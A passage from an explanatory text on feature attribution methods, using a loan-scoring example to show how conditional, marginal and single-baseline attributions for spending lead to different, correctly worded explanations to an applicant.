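The last item can be the hardest to get right. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 50, so the applicant with high income and high spending is approved with a score of 60. The software returns a conditional attribution of +2 for spending, and the lender writes to her: "Your high spending helped you get this loan." This is false, because she would have scored 80 with low spending. A correct sentence depends on the attribution:

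| Attribution to spending | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| Conditional, +2 | "Learning that you spend a lot raised the score we expected by 2 points, averaged over learning it before and after your income. Most of our big spenders have high incomes, but our formula deducts points for high spending." |
| Marginal, −10 | "Your score is 10 points lower than the average you would get if we replaced your spending with that of each of our ten past applicants in turn." |
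| Single baseline with low income and low spending, −20 | "Your score is 20 points lower than it would be if your application showed low spending." |

Without background data, the tree explainer returns −7, which is harder to describe because it mixes a conditional average with a marginal one. A lender that has to explain its scores to applicants would do better to supply background data and report the −10.
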